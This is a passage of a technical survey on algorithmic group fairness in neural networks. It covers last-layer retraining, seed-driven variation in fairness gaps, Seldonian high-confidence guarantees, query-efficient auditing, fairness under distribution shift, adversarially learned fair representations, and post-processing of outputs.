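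### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the wrong features can still have learned the right ones. In *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) tested this on a network that classified 94.6% of celebrity photographs correctly on average but only 26.8% in the worst group. They cut the hair out of the photographs, placed it on a gray background, and retrained only the last layer on 428 of these images, with equal numbers from each group. On the remaining hair-only images, worst-group accuracy was 86.3%. The earlier layers had therefore learned to recognize hair color, although standard training had done little to make the last layer rely on it alone.

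One method keeps the earlier layers fixed and trains a new last layer on a small balanced dataset with a fairness penalty. In the network tested, the last layer has about a thousand of the roughly 11 million weights, so it has far less capacity to memorize individual people. This improved every fairness measure compared with applying the penalty to the whole network, and it narrowed the difference between results on training and test data. However, accuracy was lower than when the last layer was retrained on balanced data without the penalty.

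Retraining on balanced data requires group labels, but earlier researchers had reported that retraining the last layer could help even on held-out data with the same imbalance as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, found that the benefit came mainly from better group balance in the held-out data. When the balance was the same as in the training data, retraining did no better than standard training. They had first suspected that long training collapses all the examples of a class to nearly the same internal features, and that fresh data avoids this, but in their measurements the collapse did not seem to happen within the usual training time.

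The image network and the language model in these experiments had both been pretrained on large general datasets, as had the networks of Sagawa and colleagues. Such pretraining evidently doesn't prevent poor accuracy in small groups. But Hill and colleagues did not test fairness penalties, and both models are small by current standards, so their results don't show whether penalties overfit in the same way in today's largest pretrained models.

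### Doing without group labels

Many developers do not know the sex or race of the people in their data, and some may not be allowed to record it. A simple substitute is to balance the classes. About 15% of the people in the celebrity photographs are blond, and about 6% of those are men, so blond men make up 0.9% of the data. Training the last layer on equal numbers of blond and non-blond people raises the share of blond men in its training data to 3%, without using labels for sex.

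A second method, automatic feature reweighting, gives more weight to the examples that the original network got wrong. When the last layer is retrained, each held-out example counts in proportion to

β × exp(−γ × p)

where p is the probability that the original network gave to the correct label, β corrects for class size, and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, a blond man with p = 0.10 counts 30 times as much as a blond woman with p = 0.95. Since the mistakes are concentrated in the small groups, the formula moves the data toward group balance. Hill and colleagues conclude that both methods work mainly for this reason, and that retraining on data with known, equal groups still performs best.

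The reweighting method also assumes that the labels are correct. If assessors wrongly recorded a qualified applicant as unqualified, and the network gives that applicant a high score, the probability of the recorded label is low. The formula then gives the incorrect label a large weight.

### How much fairness varies between training runs

Training a network is partly random. A number called the random seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks 50 times on census data, changing only the seed. Overall performance hardly varied, but the equalized-odds gap varied widely, even when they used any of three established methods for reducing it.

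They then varied the initial weights and the data order separately. Runs with the same data order but different initial weights had almost identical fairness gaps throughout training, with an average correlation of 0.94. When only the data order differed, the correlation was 0.04. The most recent batches largely determine the gap because they slightly shift the decision boundary, and the network's predictions are least certain for small groups. High-earning women, the rarest group, were almost twice as likely as any other group to have their predictions change as training continued.

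The order of the training data affects fairness strongly enough to be exploited. Ganesh and colleagues trained finished networks for one more pass through the same data, ordered so that the final batches had equal numbers of high- and low-earning women. This reduced the fairness gap about as much as established fairness methods did. When those batches instead had three low-earning women for every high-earning one, the gap became wider than with standard training, while overall accuracy hardly changed. An audit of the dataset would not detect the difference, since both versions use the same data.

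Fixing the seed does not remove the variation entirely. Computers that run many calculations in parallel may add numbers in a different order each time, and the rounding differences build up during training. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, Qian, Pham and colleagues trained networks 16 times with the same data, settings and seed. In the most variable case, a network with a fairness penalty, the demographic parity gap ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. For one of the standard networks, it varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. With another fairness method, one run scored 17.9% on a measure of disparate impact and another run with the same setup scored 20.4%. A US legal case had used 20% as the threshold, so only one of the two networks would pass.

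Single runs can also make a harmful method look useful. One method in the study reduced bias amplification from 7.8% to 6.1% when a single run of each network was compared, but raised the average from 7.4% to 8.7% over 16 runs. *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (Qian, 2022), a poster on the same experiments, reports that methods for reducing bias made fairness more variable between runs in 53 of 154 comparisons.

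Qian and colleagues reviewed 32 papers on fairness in deep learning from major conferences between 2016 and 2020. They found that researchers had trained their networks more than once in only about a third of the papers, so few had checked how much fairness varied between training runs. Training a large network repeatedly takes a lot of computation, but Ganesh and colleagues suggest a check that needs less. In their experiments, the fairness gaps after successive passes through the data in a single run varied about as much as the final gaps across 200 separate runs. A developer can therefore estimate the variation between runs by measuring the gap after each of the last 50 passes of one run, which takes about a fiftieth of the computation of 50 complete runs.

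## Statistical guarantees of group fairness and changes of population

Fairness varies between training runs, so a bank has to check the particular network it intends to use. The most direct way is to set aside some labeled records before training, train a network by any method, and accept it only if a test on those records establishes, with a stated confidence, that the gap between groups is below a limit. The network cannot have memorized records that were not used in training, so the test is equally valid for small and large networks.

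### The Seldonian framework

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, turned this idea into a general framework, which they named Seldonian after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user chooses a measure of unfairness g, which is positive when a classifier is unacceptable, and a tolerable probability of failure δ. For a bank that accepts a gap of up to 10 percentage points in true positive rates, g is the gap minus 0.10. The training algorithm a must then satisfy

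Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data and a(D) is the classifier that the algorithm produces from it.

The algorithm splits the data in two and uses one part to choose a candidate that is accurate and looks likely to pass the test. It uses the other part to compute an upper limit on g that holds with probability 1 − δ. If this limit is zero or lower, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

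The algorithm needs to be able to return "no solution found" because there may be too little data, or the user may have asked for criteria that contradict each other. An earlier paper on the framework, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), suggests going back to an existing baseline when this happens, but acknowledges that some applications need a new solution. The framework counts "no solution found" as fair by definition, but if the bank then returns to its loan officers, nobody has tested whether they are fairer than the rejected network. The bank could also run the test on a network it bought from another company, but *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that the framework offers no way to correct that network if it fails.

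The guarantee also counts datasets for which the algorithm returns no classifier, so it can be weaker than it sounds. If δ is 5% and the algorithm returns a classifier for only 10% of datasets, half of those classifiers could be unfair without breaking the guarantee, because they would come from only 5% of all datasets. An algorithm that never returns a classifier also satisfies the guarantee. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) therefore adds a second requirement: if a fair classifier exists, the probability of finding one must approach 1 as the amount of data grows.

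Thomas and colleagues tested the framework on the records of 43,303 Brazilian university students, predicting from entrance exams whether a student's grade point average would exceed 3.0. They enforced five fairness criteria between men and women, including demographic parity and equalized odds, with δ set to 5%. Over 250 trials, only the Seldonian algorithms reliably met all five, without a significant loss of accuracy. Two established fairness methods each violated at least one criterion. Those methods always return a classifier, even when there is too little data to show that it is fair.

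Held-out data can also guide training. In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) used the two-player game for constrained training, but gave the player who sets the penalty multipliers a separate validation set. Their bounds on how badly the classifier violates a constraint on new people depend on the size of the validation set and not on the size of the network. Cherepanova and colleagues had less success with held-out penalties, probably because those penalties acted directly on millions of weights. In the game, the validation data influence the weights only through one multiplier per constraint. The proofs assume either a perfect optimizer or strongly convex losses, so they do not cover ordinary deep networks. A final test would also need a third set of data.

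### How many people a test needs

Hoeffding's inequality gives a sample size that is valid for any network. If n independent people each receive a yes or a no, the measured rate p̂ and the true rate p satisfy

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Suppose the bank wants to know the gap between two true positive rates to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. It can estimate each rate to within 0.025, with a 2.5% chance of error for each. Setting 2 exp(−2n × 0.025²) equal to 0.025 gives n = ln(80)/0.00125, or 3,506 truly positive people in each group. If one group makes up 10% of the population and 20% of its members are positive, only one record in 50 is useful for measuring its rate. The bank therefore needs about 175,000 held-out records with known outcomes, including outcomes for people the network would refuse.

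Bounding each rate separately is simple but wasteful. Applying the inequality directly to the difference requires fewer people, and an approximation requires fewer still:

| Method | Positives per group | Held-out records |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality for each rate | 3,506 | 175,300 |
| Hoeffding's inequality for the difference | 1,476 | 73,800 |
| Normal approximation, worst case | 769 | 38,450 |

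The normal approximation assumes that errors in the measured rates follow a bell curve, which is nearly but not exactly true for samples of this size. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions quasi-Seldonian. With any of the three methods, halving the margin of error to 0.025 roughly quadruples the number of records needed.

The margin also makes the test strict. With a limit of 10 points and a margin of 5, a network passes only if its measured gap is at most 5 points. A network whose true gap is exactly 5 points would fail about half the time, even though it is well within the limit.

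### Crossing sex, race and age

Two sexes, five racial groups and four age bands form 40 subgroups. To have 95% confidence in all 40 rates at once, the bank can allow each a 0.125% chance of error. This raises the requirement from 3,506 to 5,903 positives per subgroup, so the number of subgroups matters fairly little by itself. A developer who tests 20 finished networks on two groups needs the same number of positives per group, since that also involves 40 rates.

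The larger problem is that each subgroup is small. If a racial group makes up 10% of the population and divides evenly by sex and age, each of its eight subgroups is 1.25% of the population. If 20% of a subgroup's members are positive, only one record in 400 is a positive from that subgroup, and the bank needs about 2.4 million records. A dataset the size of the Brazilian one would contain about 108 such positives, which would determine the subgroup's true positive rate only to within about 18 percentage points.

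### Auditing with fewer queries

An outside auditor who can only submit cases to a network and see its decisions has to limit the number of queries. Measuring demographic parity requires no labels, but estimating the gaps between four groups to within 0.05 still takes about 16,000 queries by Hoeffding's inequality.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, developed a method that needs fewer queries. The auditor picks one person from each group, and the network's owner reveals only how the decisions differ. With two groups, the answer is 1 if only the first person is approved, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if both get the same decision. The average answer over random pairs equals the difference between the groups' approval rates.

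The auditor reduces the number of queries by choosing which pairs to ask about. It starts with a set of candidate models, each of which predicts an answer for every pair. If all the remaining candidates agree on a pair, the auditor skips it. Otherwise, the auditor asks the owner and discards every candidate that was wrong. In favorable cases, the number of queries for an error of ε grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, whereas direct sampling needs a number proportional to 1/ε².

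Ajarra and Basu tested the method on COMPAS, German credit records and student records, using linear models, random forests and basic neural networks. After 1,000 queries, its error was generally much smaller than direct sampling's. However, the auditor's candidate models must include one that behaves like the real model, which is hard to ensure for a large network of unknown design. The auditor still needs a representative pool of people from every group. Because the method measures only approval rates, it does not help with the shortage of labeled positives.

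An owner might also give false answers to hide a bias. A more robust version of the method uses the most common answer to queries about several similar sets of people. This works if similar people usually get the same decision and the owner falsifies each answer with a probability sufficiently below one half. When the owner of a linear COMPAS model falsified each answer with a probability of 40%, the average error in the estimated gap rose from 0.019 to 0.021, though this result comes from only five runs.

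### How a change of population breaks the guarantee

A held-out test describes only the population its data came from. If next year's applicants are different, the stated confidence no longer applies. *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) gives conditions under which a fairness gap stays the same when the population changes. For demographic parity, it is enough that the distribution of inputs within each group stays the same. For equalized odds, the distribution of inputs must stay the same among people who share both a group and a true label.

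Suppose a network that approves loans has a true positive rate of 80% in both group A and group B. If B grows relative to A but the makeup of each group stays the same, the two rates stay equal. But a gap can open if the makeup of the groups changes. For example, suppose the network approves 90% of the good borrowers among A's women and B's men, but only 70% among A's men and B's women. When half the good borrowers in each group are women, both groups have a rate of 80%. If women become 80% of the good borrowers in both groups, the rate rises to 86% in A and falls to 74% in B.

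Features can change within a group too. Suppose the network approves 85% of B's good borrowers who have a salary and 60% of those who are self-employed. If the self-employed share of B's good borrowers rises from 20% to 60%, the group's true positive rate falls from 80% to 70%. In medicine, a new camera or scanner can have a similar effect.

The relationship between inputs and labels can also change. Suppose B has 50 good borrowers and the network approves 40 of them. In a recession, 20 of the approved borrowers with the same applications would default. That leaves 30 good borrowers, 20 of them approved, so the true positive rate falls from 80% to 67%. A check of demographic parity would not detect this, because the approval rate has not changed. Conversely, if a disease becomes rarer in one group but sick and healthy patients look the same as before, equalized odds still holds, but the share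 of positive decisions in that group falls.

### Medical systems in new settings

Schrouff and colleagues found several of these changes at once in a network that identified skin conditions from photographs. They trained it on 12,024 cases from an American teledermatology service. Its accuracy differed between age groups by at most 1.05 percentage points on other cases from the same service, but by up to 12.86 points on 1,843 cases from Colombia. The Colombian patients were older, three conditions differed in frequency even after adjustment for age and sex, and the images were different.

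A second network predicted which intensive care patients would stay longer than three days. Schrouff and colleagues trained it on patients in general units and tested it on patients in the same hospital's cardiac units. Adjusting its outputs to equalize odds across age groups in the general units reduced the equalized-odds gap there almost to zero, but increased it from 0.05 to 0.16 in the cardiac units. A correction fitted to one population can therefore make a network less fair in another.

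They recommend collecting data early from the places where a system will be used, and offer statistical tests to identify what has changed. These tests can miss a change when there are few cases, so a negative result does not prove that fairness will carry over.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, investigated whether networks that use signs of a patient's demographics as a shortcut to a diagnosis make unfair predictions. They studied networks in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, both on data like the training data and on external test sets. Their data included six chest X-ray datasets from around the world.

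Such testing is still far from routine. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a review from April 2026, reports that models trained at one center often perform poorly elsewhere, and that most studies don't break down their results by subgroup. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a systematic review from July 2026, rated several systems as high concern, often because the studies had not shown that the systems worked at other hospitals or for different subgroups.

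### Guarantees that allow for change

A fairness guarantee can still hold after the population changes if there is a known limit on the size of the change, though the guaranteed gap may be larger. Suppose that new people replace at most 3% of the applicants in each group. Each group's approval rate can then move by at most 3 percentage points, and the gap between the two rates by at most 6. True positive rates can change more. If 20% of each group is positive, the replaced 3% could be 15% of the group's positives, so the gap in true positive rates could grow by 30 points. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) develops general bounds for different group fairness criteria that apply whatever caused the change. Because these bounds cover so many possible changes, the worst case may be too pessimistic to be useful.

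A narrower assumption gives a tighter guarantee. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift*, introduced Shifty, a family of Seldonian algorithms for cases where only the shares of known demographic groups change. Within each of those groups, the inputs, labels and protected attributes must keep the same distribution. The developer can then estimate future rates by giving each held-out person from demographic group t the weight

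φ(t) = future share of t / present share of t

with both shares calculated among the people that the fairness criterion covers. In the example where women rise from 50% to 80% of good borrowers, each woman counts 1.6 times and each man 0.4 times. The weighted true positive rates are 86% in A and 74% in B, which are the future rates. The test can therefore reject the network before the new applicants arrive.

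If the developer knows only a range for the future shares, Shifty tests the worst case within it. For this network, the largest possible gap is 4 points if women make up between 40% and 60% of good borrowers, and 12 points if the range is 20% to 80%. With a limit of 5 points, and ignoring sampling error, the network passes for the first range and fails for the second. A wider range protects against more changes but makes "no solution found" more likely. Weighting also requires more data. With a largest weight of 1.6, the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality grows by a factor of 1.6², from 3,506 to about 9,000 positives per group.

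Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census records, enforcing fairness between Black and white people while the shares of men and women changed. When the new shares were known in advance, Shifty's failure rate after the change was always below the permitted 5%. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms were fair before the change but often unfair afterward. Shifty matched their accuracy approximately but needed slightly more data to avoid returning "no solution found". When only a range for the new shares was known, Shifty often found no solution for some of the harder fairness constraints.

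Giguere and colleagues got these results on populations they created by resampling the census, so Shifty's assumption held exactly. The Colombian dermatology cases would have violated it if only age and sex were used for weighting, because the skin conditions and images also changed within those groups. Checking the assumption requires data from the new population, and a developer with enough labeled data from it can simply repeat the original held-out test.

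## Hiding group membership from the network

Penalties, constraints and held-out tests all compare how a network treats each group. Another approach is to keep the network from telling the groups apart, so that it cannot treat them differently.

### Deleting the protected attribute

The simplest version, fairness through blindness, removes the protected attribute from the inputs. It usually fails because other inputs carry the same information. In the hiring example, the groups are equally qualified, but the records list 70% of A and only 42% of B as qualified. Suppose the company deletes the group column but keeps each applicant's district, and that 90% of A live in the north and 90% of B in the south. If the groups are equally large, the recorded chances are

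north: 0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.672
south: 0.1 × 0.70 + 0.9 × 0.42 = 0.448

With a threshold of 0.5, the network accepts everyone from the north and rejects everyone from the south. That means it accepts 90% of A and 10% of B, so deleting the column narrows the gap only from 100 percentage points to 80.

A network with many inputs can infer group membership by combining clues that are each weaker than a district. Lipton and colleagues made the general argument, which Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues recount in *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022). If the group s is a function g(x) of the other inputs x, then any rule f(x, s) equals f(x, g(x)), which needs only x. A flexible enough network can learn that rule without receiving s.

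Text reveals a lot about its writer. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) examined DeepMoji, an existing network trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. A small classifier using DeepMoji's internal features identified the writer's race 84.7% of the time, gender 67.2% and age group 67.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The race labels were estimated from dialect and location, so accuracy for race is probably higher than it would be with self-reported labels.

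### Representations without group information

If deleting a column is not enough, developers can transform all the inputs with an encoder. An encoder is a function, usually the first layers of a network, that turns the inputs x into a new list of numbers z, called a representation. The classifier receives only z. If z has the same distribution in both groups, any such classifier must approve both at the same rate.

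Zemel and colleagues proposed this in 2013 for a data owner who supplies information to companies it cannot supervise. Pitassi and Zemel (2019), in the lecture *Approaches to Fair Classification*, describe the method, which they helped to develop. It assigns each person to one of K prototypes, with probabilities P(k | x) that depend on the inputs. One term in the training objective measures how differently the method distributes the two groups over the prototypes:

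L_z = Σₖ |P(k | A) − P(k | B)|

where P(k | A) is the average probability of prototype k in group A. Other terms preserve information about the inputs and keep the predictions accurate. With two prototypes, if A's members go to the first with an average probability of 0.6 and B's with 0.4, L_z is 0.4. Training pushes it towards zero.

The guarantee from L_z = 0 depends on what the company receives. If it receives one prototype per person, drawn at random with these probabilities, any rule it uses will give both groups the same approval rate. If it receives the probabilities themselves, it can still separate the groups. For example, everyone in A might have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, while half of B has 1 and 0 and the other half has 0 and 1. Both groups average 0.5 and 0.5, but the company can tell each person's group from their individual probabilities.

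Pitassi and Zemel had first tried training the encoder against a second model that predicts the group, but found this unstable. Edwards and Storkey got this adversarial training to work in 2015, and it became one of the most common ways to hide group membership.

### Training against an adversary

Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, developed a version called LAFTR. It has four parts, all neural networks. The encoder f produces the representation z. The classifier g predicts the label y from z, the adversary h predicts the group a from z, and an optional decoder k reconstructs the original inputs from z and a. Training looks for

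min over f, g, k, max over h: α × L_class(g(z), y) + β × L_rec(k(z, a), x) + γ × L_adv(h(z), a)

The first two terms are ordinary losses for prediction and reconstruction. The third is the adversary's score, which is high when it predicts the group well. The weights α, β and γ balance the three terms. Training alternates between adjusting the encoder, classifier and decoder to lower the total, with the adversary fixed, and adjusting the adversary to raise it. This pushes the encoder to drop whatever features the adversary currently relies on.

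For demographic parity, the adversary's score is

L_adv = (share of A identified correctly) + (share of B identified correctly) − 1

The adversary's score is 0 for random guessing and 1 for perfect identification. Scoring each group separately matters when one group is small. If group A made up 90% of the data, an adversary that always answered "A" would be 90% accurate but would still score 0.

In the experiments, the encoder received the group as an input, so anyone using such an encoder must know each new person's group to hide it.

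### Why the adversary's score limits later classifiers

Madras and colleagues prove that no classifier built on the representation can have a demographic parity gap larger than the best possible adversary's score. Take any classifier that approves A more often than B, and turn it into an adversary that answers "A" for everyone approved and "B" for everyone refused. Its score is

P(approve | A) + P(refuse | B) − 1 = P(approve | A) − P(approve | B)

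which is exactly the classifier's gap. The bank that approves 60% of A and 40% of B gives an adversary that identifies 60% of each group correctly, with a score of 0.2. The best adversary does at least as well as this one, so its score is at least as high as the gap.

The result covers companies that deliberately discriminate as well as those that care only about accuracy. A similar proof works for equalized odds if the adversary also receives the true label.

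To test this, Madras and colleagues used the health records of over 60,000 patients to train an encoder to hide whether a patient was over 70. They then trained ordinary classifiers on the representation to predict ten medical conditions that had not been used to train the encoder. LAFTR had the smallest equalized-odds gap of five methods on seven of the ten. But some gaps remained large. For one condition, the differences in false positive and false negative rates added up to 0.44, compared with 0.51 for a network trained on the original records. A separate network could also predict the age group from the representation with 76.1% accuracy, compared with about 74% for always guessing the larger group.

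The theorem is sound, but it concerns the best possible adversary, and training provides only the one it happened to find.

### When the adversary fails but the information remains

Elazar and Goldberg tested whether an adversary's failure means that the information is gone. They trained text encoders on about 160,000 tweets, either to predict sentiment or to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user. An adversary tried to identify the author's race, gender or age group, and its accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, since each attribute was balanced. They then froze each encoder and trained a new classifier, the attacker, with the same design as the adversary and on the same data.

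| Task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, adversary in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

On new tweets, the attacker's accuracy at predicting race in the sentiment task rose from 56.0% to 59.7%. By Madras and colleagues' argument, a company that wanted to discriminate could use an attacker with 63.1% accuracy on balanced groups as its decision rule, which would produce a 26-point gap between the groups.

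This is probably because the encoder and the adversary change together during training. The encoder only has to defeat the adversary's latest version, whereas the attacker can train at length on a fixed encoder. Attackers also succeeded on the adversary's own training data, so memorization does not explain the result. Using five adversaries lowered the attacker's accuracy in predicting race in the sentiment task to 54.8%, but with ten the network could no longer learn the task. No variant removed the information in every setting.

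In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026), new classifiers could still recover sensitive attributes after adversarial training to remove them. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports better results. The AUC for predicting a sensitive attribute fell from 0.746 to 0.542, but the test used only linear classifiers, which can miss information that a neural network would find.

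The same limit applies to LEACE, which computes its correction directly instead of training an adversary. It gives both groups the same average representation. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that this prevents any linear model from predicting group membership better than a constant guess, but the guarantee holds only on the data used to compute the correction. A nonlinear model may still succeed. For example, if half of group A has the value −1, the other half has 1 and everyone in group B has 0, the averages are equal, but the absolute value identifies every person's group.

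### What hiding the group does to error rates

Even if group membership is perfectly hidden from the network, this produces only the kind of fairness that matches how it was hidden. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, explain that the classifier satisfies demographic parity if the representation has the same distribution in both groups overall, and equalized odds if the distribution is the same in both groups among people with the same true label.

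Like the criteria themselves, the two goals conflict when base rates differ. Suppose that positives have the average representation m₁ in both groups and negatives have m₀. If the groups' base rates are p_A and p_B, their overall averages differ by

(p_A − p_B) × (m₁ − m₀)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or if positives and negatives have the same average, in which case a linear classifier has no information to tell them apart. He and colleagues prove this incompatibility for linear methods such as LEACE.

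Parikh and colleagues measured the consequences of hiding group membership on tabular data and chest X-rays, sometimes removing positive examples to widen the difference in base rates. Most well-known methods failed to hide the group, so for the tabular data the researchers used normalizing flows, a type of invertible network that came much closer to hiding it.

| Data | What the method hides | AUC | Demographic parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
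|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Nothing | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Adult | Group overall | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| Adult | Group within each label | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Dutch | Nothing | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch | Group overall | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch | Group within each label | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

On the Dutch data, standard training almost satisfied equalized odds, but hiding the group overall created a gap of 31 points. It also reduced accuracy much more than hiding the group within each label did. Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that some loss is unavoidable when base rates differ. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) concludes that if the test data resemble the training data, removing group information that standard training would have used harms performance.

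LAFTR's results also depend on which fairness goal it is trained for. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) reports that the version trained for demographic parity had a parity gap of 0.029 but an equalized-odds gap of 0.244. The version trained for equalized odds had a parity gap of 0.125 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.074.

### Representations with a proved limit

Turning the theorem of Madras and colleagues into a usable guarantee requires knowing the best adversary's score. The best adversary predicts whichever group makes the representation z more likely. For a neural encoder, z can take infinitely many values, and nobody can compute these likelihoods exactly.

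Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2022), in *FARE*, avoid the problem by allowing only a limited number of representations. A decision tree sorts people into k cells, and everyone in a cell gets the same representation. The tree chooses its splits to separate the labels while keeping the groups mixed. The best adversary is then a matter of counting. Suppose there are three cells:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
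|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Share of group B | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Adding the larger share in each cell gives 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.2. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.2, so a classifier that can only choose among these three cells can produce a gap in approval rates of at most 20 points. A bank reaches that gap by approving only cell 1.

These shares are estimates from a sample, so the method adds a margin for sampling error in three steps. It bounds each group's share of the population, then each group's share within every cell, and then the error from averaging over the cells. Each step uses separate data, and the method splits a 5% chance of failure among the three. The resulting certificate covers every classifier trained on the representation, including a neural network.

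In one test on health records, a classifier had 79.3% accuracy and a measured gap of 26.2 points, and the certified upper limit on the gap was 39.1 points. Jovanović and colleagues then trained 24 other classifiers on the same representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible. All had gaps below 39.1 points, but some had gaps above 26.2, so testing only the first classifier would have understated the risk.

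The restriction lowered the best accuracy by up to 1.5 points compared with a classifier trained on the original data. On five new prediction tasks, classifiers with measured gaps of at most 20 points had certificates between 48 and 73, too high to reassure most regulators. The certificate also holds only if future people come from the same population as those in the data. A small decision tree can sort loan applicants by income and age, but it is poorly suited to photographs, where useful features take many layers to compute.

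Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the neural encoder and apply the Seldonian approach in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*. After fixing the encoder, they train an adversary and run the held-out test on the adversary's gap. In their experiments, the representations stayed within the user's limit in at least 90% of trials, as intended, while LAFTR and several other methods often exceeded it on test data. But the proof assumes that the adversary is the best possible one, so the stated confidence would not cover a different kind of model that could identify the group better.

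### Networks that learn the group in order to be fair

Lohaus and colleagues found that networks trained with a fairness penalty can become better at recognizing a person's group as they become fairer, even though they never receive the group as an input. Many developers use such a penalty without trying to hide the group, and assume that the network can't detect it because it isn't an input.

They used 202,599 photographs of celebrities and nine attributes, such as "smiling", "young" and "male". For each of the 72 ways to pick one attribute to predict and another to protect, they trained a ResNet50, a standard image network, twelve times, each with a different weight on a demographic parity penalty. The penalty was the squared difference between the groups' average scores. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier to predict the protected attribute from the last layer.

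In 71 of the 72 combinations, a stronger penalty went with higher accuracy in predicting the protected attribute, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. When the network predicted whether a person was labeled attractive, accuracy in identifying sex rose by more than 8 points, to 98%. The pattern was similar with a smaller network, with a second photo collection, and with "massaging", a method that changes some training labels to equalize the groups' positive rates.

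This makes sense because, as in the bank example, the most accurate way to equalize approval rates is to use a different threshold for each group, and a network can do this only if it can tell which group each person belongs to.

However, the presence of group information does not prove that a network uses it. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025), a network trained on balanced data revealed the protected attribute about as clearly as biased networks did, yet had much higher worst-group accuracy. Lohaus and colleagues therefore also compared decisions. They built a network with two outputs, or heads, on the same last layer z(x). One head, f, predicts the label, and the other, g, predicts the group. After training, they combined the two:

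F(x) = f(x) + a₁ × g(x) + a₂

The number a₁ sets how much the predicted group shifts the score, and a₂ moves the threshold for everyone. They chose both on validation data, to get the most accurate classifier within a given parity gap. Because each head is a weighted sum of the same features, the combination collapses into a single head:

F(x) = (w_f + a₁ × w_g) · z(x) + (b_f + a₁ × b_g + a₂)

where w and b are the weights and constants of the two heads. The finished network has the same structure as an ordinary one, and nothing in its design reveals that it adjusts scores by group.

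This explicit method was at least as reliable as the penalty. When Lohaus and colleagues required an 80% cut in the parity gap between men and women, the explicit method achieved it on all eight prediction tasks, while the penalty did so on only one. For the "attractive" label, its accuracy was 77.0%, compared with 77.2% for a method that is given each person's sex. It also needs only one training run, since developers can change a₁ and a₂ afterwards.

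With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, the two-headed network also matched the penalized networks' decisions about as closely as a penalized network retrained from a different random seed did. Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's predicted sex with a typical value for the other sex. For the fairest networks predicting "attractive", this changed up to 30% of decisions, compared with roughly 7% from retraining alone. With massaging, it changed up to 35%.

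The swap used the two-headed copy, so its results apply to the penalized network only as far as the two networks match. Since retraining also changes some decisions, the method cannot establish that a particular person got a different result because of their sex. Where the penalty barely reduced the parity gap, as for "smiling", few decisions changed. But a difference between 7% and 30% is hard to explain if the network does not use sex. Omitting the protected attribute from the inputs is therefore no evidence that a network does not use it, which matters where the law restricts group-specific cutoffs.

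Lohaus and colleagues limit their conclusion to some methods on some datasets. They did not test encoders trained to hide group membership, and they do not expect the last layer of such networks to show the same pattern. They leave open whether earlier layers still separate the groups.

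## Adjusting the outputs of a trained network

If a penalized network ends up treating the groups differently anyway, a developer can instead treat them differently openly, after training. Hardt and colleagues proposed this in the paper that defined equalized odds. Their method keeps the network's weights and changes only the rule that turns its output into a decision. The new rule depends on the output, the person's group and sometimes a random draw. The method needs no access to the training process, so a bank can apply it to a network it bought.

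### Mixing decisions at random

Suppose a network approves or refuses 100 applicants from each group, half of whom would repay. The false positive rate is 20% in both groups, but the true positive rate is 80% in A and 60% in B. A new rule for one group needs two numbers: the probability p₁ of approving someone the network approved, and the probability p₀ of approving someone it refused. The group's rates (TPR for true positives, FPR for false positives) become

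new TPR = p₁ × TPR + p₀ × (1 − TPR)
new FPR = p₁ × FPR + p₀ × (1 − FPR)

With two groups, there are four numbers to choose. The average loss and the equalized-odds conditions are both linear in these numbers, so a small linear program can find the best rule exactly and avoid the convergence problems of constrained training.

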